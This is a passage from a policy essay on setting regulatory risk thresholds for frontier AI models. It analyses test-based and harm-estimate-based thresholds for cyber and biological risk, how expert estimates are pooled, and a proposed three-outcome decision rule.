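A regulator could avoid some of these arguments by basing the threshold on test results alone. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds for all AI companies, and their rule for cyberattacks works this way. A model would need extra safeguards once it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, within a fixed limit on how much text it may process, at a rate above zero.

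In April 2026, the rule would have treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike, although they acted differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated its model "High" on its own cyber scale and added safeguards, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

Anterola and colleagues state their rule in terms of a confidence interval to keep one lucky attempt from deciding the matter. The rule applies when the lower end of the interval is above zero. For 2 successes in 10 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so the rule applies. But with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. It is about 0.25% for 1 success in 10 attempts, so one lucky attempt would still be enough. Requiring the lower end to be above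 1% would fix this, because 2 successes in 10 would then count and 1 would not.

A rule like this doesn't require agreement on the probability of harm, and the people who wrote it say they would keep it even if their harm estimates changed. But someone had to decide that completing a simulated attack should trigger safeguards. Experts who disagree about what the test means will also disagree about that decision, even if the final rule doesn't show it.

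The proposal for AI that automates AI research also avoids estimating harm, because nothing like it has happened before. It would apply when a model causes AI to progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. To apply it, experts would have to agree on how to measure progress and which past trend to use.

### Thresholds that depend on estimated harm

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues also estimate the harm itself, mostly with illustrative single values. They plan to replace these with expert estimates and haven't yet run the ranges through a simulation. Using their central figures, they estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. All their dollar figures are proportional to the current cost of cybercrime, which they put at $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from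 $100 billion to $1 trillion.

Varying only that input across its interval puts the added harm at about $14 billion to $136 billion a year, far above the $1 billion used for comparison. (California law uses $1 billion for damage from a single incident, so it is only a rough guide to a yearly total.) The strength of the safeguards needed to bring the harm below $1 billion is much less certain. At the central estimate, they could leave only 1.5% of the exposure that public access would create, but across the interval that limit runs from about 0.7% to 7%. Safeguards that left 3% would be enough if the harm were at the low end of its range, but not at the high end. The true range is wider because the other inputs are also uncertain.

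For biological weapons, the authors conclude that nobody yet has the evidence to set a working threshold, but they describe what one might look like. Experts would estimate how much AI improves an attacker's chances at the hardest practical stages, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold would be met if the 90th percentile of the results was at least a specified improvement, such as a doubling.

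This rule applies when more than a tenth of the simulated results show AI more than doubling the chances. On an equally weighted panel of nine, the size of SaferAI's, each expert supplies about 11% of the results, so one expert who is sure that AI more than doubles the chances would trigger the rule even if the other eight were sure that it doesn't. On a panel of twenty, it would take three such experts. The rule would also apply if everyone on the panel of nine thought there was an 11% chance that AI more than doubles the chances, so it doesn't distinguish a lone dissenter from a mildly worried consensus.

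### One limit with estimates on both sides

Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several risk models instead of one, and they regard disagreement between models as useful information. People can trust an answer more when models with different assumptions produce similar results, and comparing models whose results differ shows which assumptions matter most. Models can also give different estimates of a risk's size while showing that the same safeguard would reduce it most. The paper lists combining the models and explaining their disagreements to policymakers as open problems.

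One of its suggestions is to average the models and give more weight to those that have predicted well, as weather forecasters do. No model has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, so the weights would again depend on judgement.

Experts who agree on which safeguard is best can still disagree about whether a rule with a single limit requires it. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards if a model's expected yearly harm is above $1 billion. If one team estimates $200 million and another estimates $2 billion, only the second estimate is above the limit.

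The three-step attack has the same problem. If the regulator sets the limit at a 10% chance of success, one expert's estimate (0.8%) is below it and the other's (21.6%) is above it. Pooling first gives 6.4%, below the limit, while pooling last gives 11.2%, above it. Unless the regulator specifies how to combine the estimates, the analyst makes the decision by choosing the order, probably without meaning to.

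The wording of the rule can also let one expert decide the outcome. SaferAI says its method could support claims such as "we can be 90% confident" that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. If a regulator demanded that much confidence before requiring safeguards, one sceptic on a panel of nine could block them, because the other eight supply only 89% of the results. The proposed biological rule also uses 90%, but it puts the burden of proof on the opposite side, so one worried expert could trigger safeguards.

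Jackson and colleagues think that setting or enforcing limits may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. Their workshop also noted that many current models may give only lower bounds, because they leave out most of the ways harm could happen. If so, a model whose central estimate is just under the limit gives little assurance. But a regulator that always acts on the highest estimate depends on one extreme expert as much as it would under the worst-case decision rule.

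A better rule would have three outcomes. If every credible estimate is below the limit, the company may go ahead. If every estimate is above it, the company must adopt the safeguards. If the estimates fall on both sides, the company must adopt temporary safeguards and pay for tests of whatever the experts disagree about most. In the three-step example, the experts disagree equally about all three steps, so the company might test the one that is cheapest to check.

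This rule would need a deadline, or a company could stay in the middle category for years by finding one expert who thinks the risk is low. It would also need a default in case the experts still disagree at the deadline. Compulsory safeguards seem the safer default when the possible harm is very large and the safeguards can be lifted later. The regulator could keep them only while at least two experts with separate evidence put the risk above the limit, so that a single outlier could not prolong them indefinitely. It would have to set this minimum before seeing the estimates, for the same reason that it should choose the pooling rule in advance.
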